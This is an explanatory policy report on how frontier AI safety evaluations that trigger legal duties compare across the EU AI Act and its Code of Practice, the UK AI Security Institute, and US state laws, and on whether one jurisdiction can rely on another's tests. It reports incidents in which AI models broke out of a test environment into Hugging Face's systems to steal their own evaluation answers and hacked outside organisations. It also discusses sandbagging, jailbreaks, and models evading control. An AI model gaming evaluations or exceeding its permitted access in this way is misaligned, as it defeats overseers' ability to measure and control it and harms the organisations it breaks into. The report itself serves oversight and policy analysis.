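# Cross-border harmonization and mutual recognition of AI trigger evaluations

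## What trigger evaluations are and how one jurisdiction can rely on another's

A trigger evaluation is a test of an AI model whose result activates a legal duty or a safeguard the developer has promised. Developers of the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models, face testing duties or expectations in the European Union, several US states, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea. A developer that offers one model in several of these places may have to test for the same danger more than once, and an authority may receive a report of tests run under foreign rules. Whether the authority can use that report depends on how much of the foreign work it is willing to accept without repeating it.

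### From a test to a duty

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that testers present to a model. The simplest evaluations use multiple-choice questions, and a program counts the right answers. Open-ended questions need a grader, often a second language model that follows a marking scheme.

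*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also describes methods that take more work. In agent evaluations, the model gets software tools and works through a multi-step task. In red teaming, experts probe what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as a search engine. The institute plans to begin with automated tests that take a few days and, if these turn up something worrying, move on to expert work that can take several weeks.

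A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The model may have refused the question, misread the format or needed a tool it did not have. Testers therefore use prompting, tools, a computing budget and fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of examples) to bring out the best a model can do, a practice called capability elicitation. UK AISI admitted that it was still a long way from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a determined user might. Because a score depends on the testers' effort as well as the model, anyone who reads a foreign score needs to know how hard the testers tried.

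Anthropic's tests of whether a model can help people create biological weapons show how a result leads to a safeguard. The American company, which makes the Claude models, publishes a safety framework that lists the risks the company tests for and what it will do at each threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic described one threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic science training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company ran uplift trials, which measured how much the model, without its safeguards, improved a novice's attempt at creating a bioweapon. Biosecurity experts graded the attempts. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, called the model's performance "significantly greater" than that of Google search or earlier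 models.

Anthropic then switched on stronger safeguards, which it described in *Activating ASL3 Protections*. They included classifiers, programs that screen prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information, and more than a hundred security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but its policy also required the stronger safeguards when it could not yet show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out this kind of help.

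Anthropic's later findings are firmer. In September 2026 it judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It released the general version of the model with biological safeguards. Such judgments don't rest on a fixed pass mark. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Someone has to weigh several kinds of evidence, and two competent people could weigh them differently.

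These are promises by a company, but such promises can easily become legally binding. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts eleven other companies with similar frameworks and traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to them. Where a law obliges a developer to follow its own framework, an authority can enforce the thresholds the developer wrote.

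### Scope thresholds and capability results

The word "threshold" has two different meanings. A scope threshold determines whether a law applies to a developer or a model at all, based on a figure such as the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or the number of users. Computing power is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Laws count the total for the whole of training, so they use very large numbers such as 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). A developer can work out all of these figures from its own records before any testing.

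A capability result, by contrast, comes from an evaluation, such as the Claude Opus 4 trials, and determines what the developer must do once the law applies. Computing power serves as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But a model can exceed a computing threshold and prove harmless in every test, and a smaller model with a dangerous skill can fall outside the law. UK AISI used computing power to choose which systems to test, and conceded that this method could miss others that pose risks.

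*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a 2024 comparison of eight policy frameworks by John Howell and Stephanie Ifayemi of the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends that governments agree early on which models their rules cover, since the measures a law demands tend to depend on the models it covers. (The paper calls part of this task setting "agreed capability thresholds for regulation", which shows how easily the two meanings of "threshold" are confused.) This advice is sensible for people drafting laws, but it matters less than it seems to for a developer planning its tests. If two laws apply from different computing levels, one test of a model above both levels can still satisfy both laws. If they apply from the same level but cover different dangers or require different evidence, the developer needs two tests.

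### Who tests and who decides

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models and can investigate breaches of the AI Act. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models for the British government. South Korea also has an AI safety institute. China's appeared around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, according to *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

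The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, runs the questionnaire through which developers report how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. It has also long studied how regulators in different countries can rely on one another.

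Most of these bodies do measurement work, and few can order a developer to do anything. Thurnherr and colleagues stress that the AI Office is a regulator and UK AISI is not. National interests also play a part. CAISI (2026) says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

### Five degrees of reliance

Suppose one authority has a report on a model's biological capabilities, and a second authority wants to use it. The second can rely on the first one's work to varying degrees.

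| Degree of reliance | What the second authority takes over | What it still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Definitions | Designs and runs the test, interprets it, decides |
| Shared test method | Tasks, scoring rules, rules for elicitation | Runs the test, interprets it, decides |
| Shared raw data | Full records of the test | Analyses the records, decides |
| Accepted test result | The finding | Compares the finding with its own threshold, decides |
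| Accepted decision | The conclusion about what the developer must do | Reviews whether to go on accepting such decisions |

An authority that adopts a shared vocabulary gives up little more than its own habits of wording, but organizations do use the same terms differently. The Network calls one set of tasks an "evaluation" and warns that others call it a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. "Elicitation" is a trickier term, because the Network uses it for work that brings out abilities to whatever level the purpose of the test requires, which need not be the model's upper limit. A regulator who assumes that the testers looked for that limit could badly misread their report. Definitions in statutes are harder to align, because a legislature has to change them. Anthropic, for instance, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its policy and addresses California's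 legal definition in separate documents.

An authority that adopts a shared test method can no longer choose its own tasks and scoring rules, or change them without consulting its partners. Even with a shared method, authorities may get different scores. The Network wants everyone to use the same scoring for the same test but allows prompts to vary, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do. It also warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it.

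The members have run joint exercises, including one described in the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Their joint written guidance of July 2026 covers only automated tests. It leaves out red teaming and uplift studies, the kind of evidence that mattered for Claude Opus 4, as well as the interpretation of results. UK AISI advises against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. The agreed method is therefore much more developed for tests that can start an inquiry than for tests that might settle it.

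If the second authority uses the first's raw data instead of running the test itself, it cannot try another prompt or follow up an odd answer, but it can regrade the answers and draw its own conclusions. For that, the records must include the model's inputs and outputs, the grader's logs, the model version, the hosting provider, the exact code and all the settings, as the Network recommends for any evaluation.

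For its part, the first authority gives up secrecy. Transcripts of a biological-weapons test may contain dangerous information or a developer's trade secrets, and UK AISI restricts such material to named staff who need it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutions work separately where a test involves highly sensitive information. A government may therefore find it easier to share its conclusion than its evidence, although the other side needs more trust to accept a conclusion alone.

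An authority that accepts a test result still makes its own decision but no longer checks the evidence, so it has to be sure that the tester was competent and know exactly what was tested. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risk, covers several variants of one OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards. In a test of evading biological screening, an early variant with the outer filters off rarely refused requests, while the variants with full production safeguards always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters. A foreign authority told only whether "the model" refused would not know which variant or safeguards the result applied to.

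The OECD's *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016) says that checks on whether a product meets the rules should be stricter the more damage a faulty product could do, while a supplier's own declaration may be enough for low-risk goods. Tests of whether an AI model can help with weapons are clearly high-risk, so they call for care.

An authority that accepts another's decision gives up its own judgment of how much risk is tolerable. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, its rule called for safeguards unless the company could show that the model was comfortably below the threshold. An authority that required safeguards only on proof that the model had crossed the threshold could have accepted all the same findings and required none, and neither would have made a scientific mistake. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore leave room for each jurisdiction to set risk thresholds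 that follow its own priorities and tolerance for risk, even where the methods of measurement are aligned. UK AISI also thought the science too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe, and an authority that accepted a foreign all-clear would be relying on something close to such a certification.

### Harmonization, mutual recognition and deemed compliance

Harmonization means making the rules or test methods of several jurisdictions the same or compatible. It mainly covers the first two degrees, vocabulary and method, but can extend to thresholds. Two authorities with identical rules can still each insist on running the test, because harmonization does not oblige either to accept the other's results. In its policy, Anthropic asks countries to harmonize their "standards of evidence", which would reduce differences in how they interpret the same result, but each country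 would still interpret it for itself.

Mutual recognition, which belongs at the fourth degree, is an agreement under which each jurisdiction accepts results produced under the other's system. An authority can accept a foreign laboratory's finding and still apply its own threshold to it. The OECD (2016) distinguishes this from recognition of equivalence, in which countries accept that different requirements achieve the same objective. Equivalence is closer to the fifth degree. The OECD expects it mostly between countries with similar approaches to regulation and in well-defined areas, which do not yet include frontier AI testing.

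Deemed compliance is a rule under which one authority treats meeting a foreign authority's requirement as meeting its own. It normally reaches the fifth degree, because the foreign requirement substitutes for the domestic one. A jurisdiction can adopt the rule alone, without a treaty or anything in return. The OECD's *Best Practice Principles on International Regulatory Co-operation* describes unilateral recognition of foreign requirements as flexible and quick, and cites its use for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, the foreign authority may later change its requirement without consulting the jurisdiction that relies on it.

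The Open Data Institute found little research on which forms of regulatory cooperation work best, and when, so it is hard to predict from other fields how well any of these would work for AI. Thurnherr and colleagues place mutually recognized evaluation results at the closest of their four levels of engagement between the AI Office and UK AISI, but such recognition has a practical limit. The AI Office could use a British result when it decides whether a developer has complied with the AI Act. UK AISI could learn from a European result, but it enforces no rules, so it has no legal duty that the result could satisfy.

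## What the European Union and the United Kingdom ask developers to test

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them, and leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code. The United Kingdom has no such law, and UK AISI tests models only when developers agree to provide them. Almost all of a developer's planning for the two jurisdictions therefore concerns the EU.

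### Which models the EU law covers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that stems from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread through the many products built on the model. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception.

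The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, number of users and performance in capability evaluations. In the EU, a test result can therefore bring a model under the law as well as determine what the developer must do afterwards.

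The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code assumed only 5 to 15 developers would face these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the code, they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update it, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capability.

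### The duty to evaluate and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article does not specify a protocol, danger or score. Until a European harmonised standard exists, developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

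The Code's safety and security chapter, one of three, deals with dangerous capabilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. However, the European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance in other ways.

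Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's list of signatories does not include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Act still binds non-signatories that offer a covered model in the EU, but they must show in another way that their testing is adequate. Many smaller companies on the list have no model with systemic risk, so fewer developers run the tests described here than have signed.

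### What a signatory must test for

Under the chapter, a signatory must assess each covered model for four named risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The model could help someone cause an attack or accident, for instance by making a weapon much easier for a novice to obtain.
- Cyber offence. The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.
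- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Harmful manipulation. Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The signatory also has to look for other systemic risks, in categories ranging from public health to fundamental rights. A set of tests that covers only weapons and hacking would therefore be incomplete in the EU.

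During development, the signatory runs lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute. If the results are worrying, it looks more closely, much as UK AISI does. Every covered model still needs a full assessment before release, whatever the early tests showed. The signatory must then update its report to the AI Office when the model changes materially, and at least every six months for its most capable models unless an exception applies.

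### What makes a test good enough

Appendix 3 of the chapter contains the quality rules for the full assessment. The tests must have internal validity, meaning that results are as accurate as possible within the test itself. A developer can show this by running enough trials, keeping the test questions out of the training data and reading the transcripts closely. Such checks matter because a score obtained with stolen answers would not measure what the testers intended. In July 2026, according to The Next Web, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation.

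The tests also need external validity, which means the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can document how its test environment differs from real use. Finally, the tests must be reproducible, so other people with the same data, code and conditions should get consistent results. The developer can have an independent party repeat the test, or securely give the AI Office what it needs to repeat it.

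Appendix 3 requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it in the scenario being assessed. If the scenario involves a criminal group that could fine-tune the model, for example, prompting alone is not enough. Developers must also give the model the tools it will probably have in real products, and guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A test with only as much elicitation as its purpose requires would follow the Network's guidance on elicitation but could still fall short of Appendix 3.

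For most risks and methods, the chapter also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing the tests. Testers should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. To the extent that the developer relies on safeguards to call the model safe, testers must also test those safeguards, including against deliberate attempts to get round them.

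None of these rules prescribes a particular set of tasks. Two developers could comply while using different tests for cyber offence, and nobody could directly compare their scores. The EU has harmonized the quality of testing much more than its content. This lets developers keep good tests of their own, but makes it harder for authorities to compare models.

### External evaluators and "similarly safe" models

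Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and good information security, and they must be financially and operationally independent of the developer. The chapter does not require them to be accredited or based in the EU.

A developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Developers may be able to use this exception often, since few organisations can competently test for risks such as biological weapons, but they must justify using it to the AI Office.

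The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. To use it for a given risk, the developer has to establish three things:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of both general ability and ability relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
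- It knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might well qualify, but a new flagship almost certainly would not, because its developer built it to score higher. The developer of a qualifying model can also skip some later duties, such as giving external evaluators free access after release. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

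This exemption lets a developer use an old result in place of a new test, but only within the European system. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. A favourable British finding would not qualify a newer model as a reference model. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to judge it, which will usually rule out a competitor's closed model.

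### Who sets the pass mark

For each of the four named risks, the signatory developer defines its own measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It explains which safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk would be acceptable. It then adds a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. The developer must not go ahead until it has made the risk acceptable.

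The AI Office receives the full safety framework and the reasons behind each decision to release a model, so it can question a lenient threshold. But its review starts from the developer's own account. The Future Society and other groups complained about this in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about evaluation results.

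This freedom lets a developer that sells in several countries write one set of tiers and use it in the EU and elsewhere, provided it can defend the tiers to the AI Office. But an authority abroad learns little from a statement that a model "passed" in the EU unless it also knows how the developer defined passing.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require safeguards, and restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

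In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves these formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. Even so, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

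The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, saying the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". In November the Commission followed up by asking how the two companies had changed their risk assessments.

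The Act may not cover such incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face break-in. Signatories of the Code, though, have agreed to manage systemic risk throughout development, which may be more than the Act requires.

The AI Office is also buying its own tests. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a call for tenders that shares its title with the law, has six lots, five of them for particular systemic risks. Contractors are to model each risk, work out corresponding thresholds and develop evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. Keeping the tests private stops developers from training their models on the questions, but developers also can't run the tests in advance, so even careful preparation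 won't guarantee that their results agree with the AI Office's.

The contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks went to a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the work includes assessments of frontier models as well as benchmarks. SecureBio is developing the biological tests and has a similar contract with CAISI in the United States (SecureBio, 2026). The EU and the United States could therefore end up with related tests, without any agreement between them, because they hired the same specialists.

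By early December 2026 the AI Office did not appear to have published results from any test of its own, although Anthropic had agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Staffing may be part of the explanation. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, but the New York Times counted about 40 in September 2026. Since August the office has had a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose job includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

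The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the main changes do not concern these tests. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for most high-risk systems, which are AI systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also mentions a new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that the start of enforcement for general-purpose models stayed at 2 August 2026. A reported delay to the Act therefore does not necessarily apply to these tests.

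### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

UK AISI, a directorate of the British science ministry, has no regulatory powers, so a developer can decline to give it access to a model. If the institute finds a dangerous capability, it can tell the developer and the government, but it can't block the release or order new safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's contracts give a good idea of what it tests. In *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, the institute sought outside help with tests of hacking and of models' ability to act on their own. *AISI ChemBio* (2025) was a notice for automated tests of chemistry and biology knowledge. The institute also set up a fund to buy more tests of dangerous capabilities from outside suppliers, under a contract worth £2.3 million. In the notice for that contract, UK AI Security Institute (2025) described research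 on whether models refuse harmful requests and on jailbreaks, ways of getting round those refusals.

These subjects overlap heavily with the EU's list. Chemistry and biology cover much of the first risk on that list, hacking matches cyber offence, and autonomous action relates to loss of control. The contracts have no clear counterpart to harmful manipulation, but they are only part of the institute's work, so it may test for manipulation in other ways.

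The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful AI models. No such law appears to have come into force by December 2026, and testing still depends on agreement. There is no published British pass mark, so a developer that wants to plan ahead has to ask the institute what it wants to test and which version of the model it needs.

### Whether one test can serve both

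A test that meets Appendix 3 should also be useful to UK AISI, which can read the results, check the method and decide where to look further. The developer can reuse much of the practical preparation, since both the institute and an external evaluator under the Code may need a version of the model with few safeguards, enough time and a secure way to work. But the institute exists to run its own tests, and it may still run them after receiving a good European report.

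The Code gives no special weight to results from foreign institutes. Its rules for listing possible risks mention the Network, under its former name, and require signatories to take account of relevant information from such initiatives if the AI Office has endorsed them for that purpose. This information could add a risk to a developer's list, but it doesn't excuse the developer from testing for it. The Code also allows reliance on international standards that cover its provisions, which could support shared methods but not the acceptance of a particular British result. The Act's route for testing bodies in other countries applies to high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

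A developer can still use a British result in its European documentation in two ways. UK AISI might qualify as an external evaluator, since the criteria don't exclude a foreign public body with the right expertise and independence. The developer would have to ensure the work met Appendix 3, which could be difficult if the institute chose the tasks and kept the details secret. Alternatively, the developer can report the finding as evidence alongside its own tests. It must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and say whether input from governments or other outsiders influenced its decision to release the model.

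An unfavourable finding by UK AISI might therefore have legal consequences in the EU that it lacks in the UK. If UK AISI discovered that a model was much better at hacking than the developer had thought, the developer could lawfully ignore the finding in Britain. Under the Code, it would probably have to reconsider whether the risk was acceptable and update its report to the AI Office. But signatories may redact their reports where the national security laws that bind them require it, so the AI Office might learn that a finding existed without seeing enough to judge it. It would then need access to the model to run a test itself.

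## What US states and the federal government ask developers to test

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. None of them prescribes a test, so a developer can run one set of tests for all three states. The laws differ more in what developers must report, how quickly they must report it, and whether someone independent must check their work. The federal government tests models only when developers agree.

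### Three laws from one template

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the entire original text, and much of the new version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's law word for word. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

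Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Most of it also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But the duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028, according to the text of the law (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
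|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Harm the law covers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Who chooses and runs the tests | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
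| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and, for most reports, the attorney general |

### Which developers the laws cover

The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's. Any later fine-tuning or other substantial training counts toward the threshold. The law applies as soon as a developer starts training a model that it intends to take past that level. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations would have testing duties under EU law but not under the state laws.

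The revenue threshold matters just as much. Only a "large frontier developer", one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must have a framework and publish the results of its risk assessments. A company with less revenue that trains an equally powerful model must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to show that it tested for it.

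Few models exceed the computing threshold today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm also notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, wherever the company is based. A Chinese or French developer with enough revenue could therefore need a framework to comply with California law.

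The thresholds may also change, because from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. Its recommendations must align with any federal definition that fits the purposes of the state's law.

### Which dangers they have to assess

All three laws use the same definition of "catastrophic risk". The harm must reach the level shown in the table, and the model must materially contribute to it in one of three ways:

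- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The states' list is narrower than the EU's. It omits harmful manipulation, and it covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a criminal group that closely supervised the model would seem to fall outside the states' wording, although the EU's category of cyber offence would include it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and harms than any current state law. A developer that has prepared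 for the EU will already have tested for most of what the states require, but it should check that its tests of autonomous behaviour cover crimes such as theft and extortion.

The states also exclude risks from information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form elsewhere, as long as the other source is not itself an AI model of this kind. An uplift study that compares the model with a search engine directly addresses whether this exclusion applies. A multiple-choice test may show that a model knows a lot of virology, but not whether that knowledge is already in textbooks.

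### How the laws require testing without choosing the tests

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, assesses whether a model has reached them, and applies safeguards in response. It must also cover how the company reviews this evidence before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. New York and Illinois list the same topics. In each state the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, so the company is legally required to do what it says there.

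Suppose a company promises in its framework to run an uplift trial with novices before every major release, and to strengthen its safeguards if the novices do much better with the model than without it. No official has to approve the trial or its pass mark. But if the company skips the trial, or gets a worrying result and doesn't strengthen the safeguards, it breaks the law. In New York, the attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Daily Herald reports the same $3 million maximum in Illinois, and an earlier version of the Illinois bill applied the penalties to missed audits as well as failures to follow a framework.

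*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains the reasons for this design. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore relies on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it lets government check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

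The weakness is that a developer can lower its legal risk by promising less. A framework that commits to a named test and a fixed score is easy to enforce. If the framework instead lets the company weigh several kinds of evidence, as Anthropic's does, an attorney general would struggle to prove that the company had judged wrongly.

The laws do constrain developers in some ways. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop a test. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase that the California and Illinois laws don't include. According to Singer and colleagues, the amount of detail in frameworks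 is one of the early choices that will shape California's regime for years.

A detailed framework can still allow weak tests. The state laws have no counterpart to Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets rules on elicitation, testing time and access to model versions with few safeguards. A developer could therefore comply in all three states with tests that the AI Office would consider too weak. As with the EU's rules, a foreign authority would have to read the developer's framework to learn what compliance meant.

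### What developers publish and file

When a large developer releases a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developer took under its framework. The developer can include this information in its system card, the document that companies commonly publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.

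Another authority can learn from a summary what the developer found, but the summary need not include the tasks, prompts or transcripts needed to reanalyse the evidence. Developers may also redact the summary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

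The state rules also cover models that a developer uses only internally. A framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer then sends the state a confidential summary of each assessment, normally every three months. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule, while New York requires its regulator to agree to the new schedule. These rules cover models before release much more clearly than the EU AI Act does.

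Under the states' rules, an incident is reportable only if it involves actual catastrophic harm, death or bodily injury, or a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models stole test answers, would probably not have qualified on the theft alone. A developer could therefore have a serious problem with its evaluations and not owe the states an incident report, although it might still have to mention the problem in its assessment summaries.

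### Outside evaluators and the Illinois audit

California and New York considered requiring outside evaluators but decided against it. The idea gained support after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in September 2024 and commissioned a report on frontier AI policy. That report, published in June 2025, proposed evaluations by independent experts.

According to CSIS, the first version of California's SB 53 did not require developers to retain a third-party evaluator. Legislators added that requirement in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. New York's bill included one from the beginning, but it met fierce opposition and is not in the signed law. Both states instead require a developer to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, and a developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

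Illinois went further by requiring an annual independent audit. This applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Lawmakers delayed the start from 2027, according to the Daily Herald, and clarified the auditor's qualifications and the audit's contents in response to Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. MultiState points out that the delay gives people time to build auditing expertise.

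The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law on frameworks. In practice this means finding out whether the company:

- has a framework that covers all the required topics, and has reviewed it every year;
- has followed it, including any promises about tests, thresholds and safeguards;
- has published its transparency reports and sent the state its summaries on internal use;
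- has avoided materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its own compliance.

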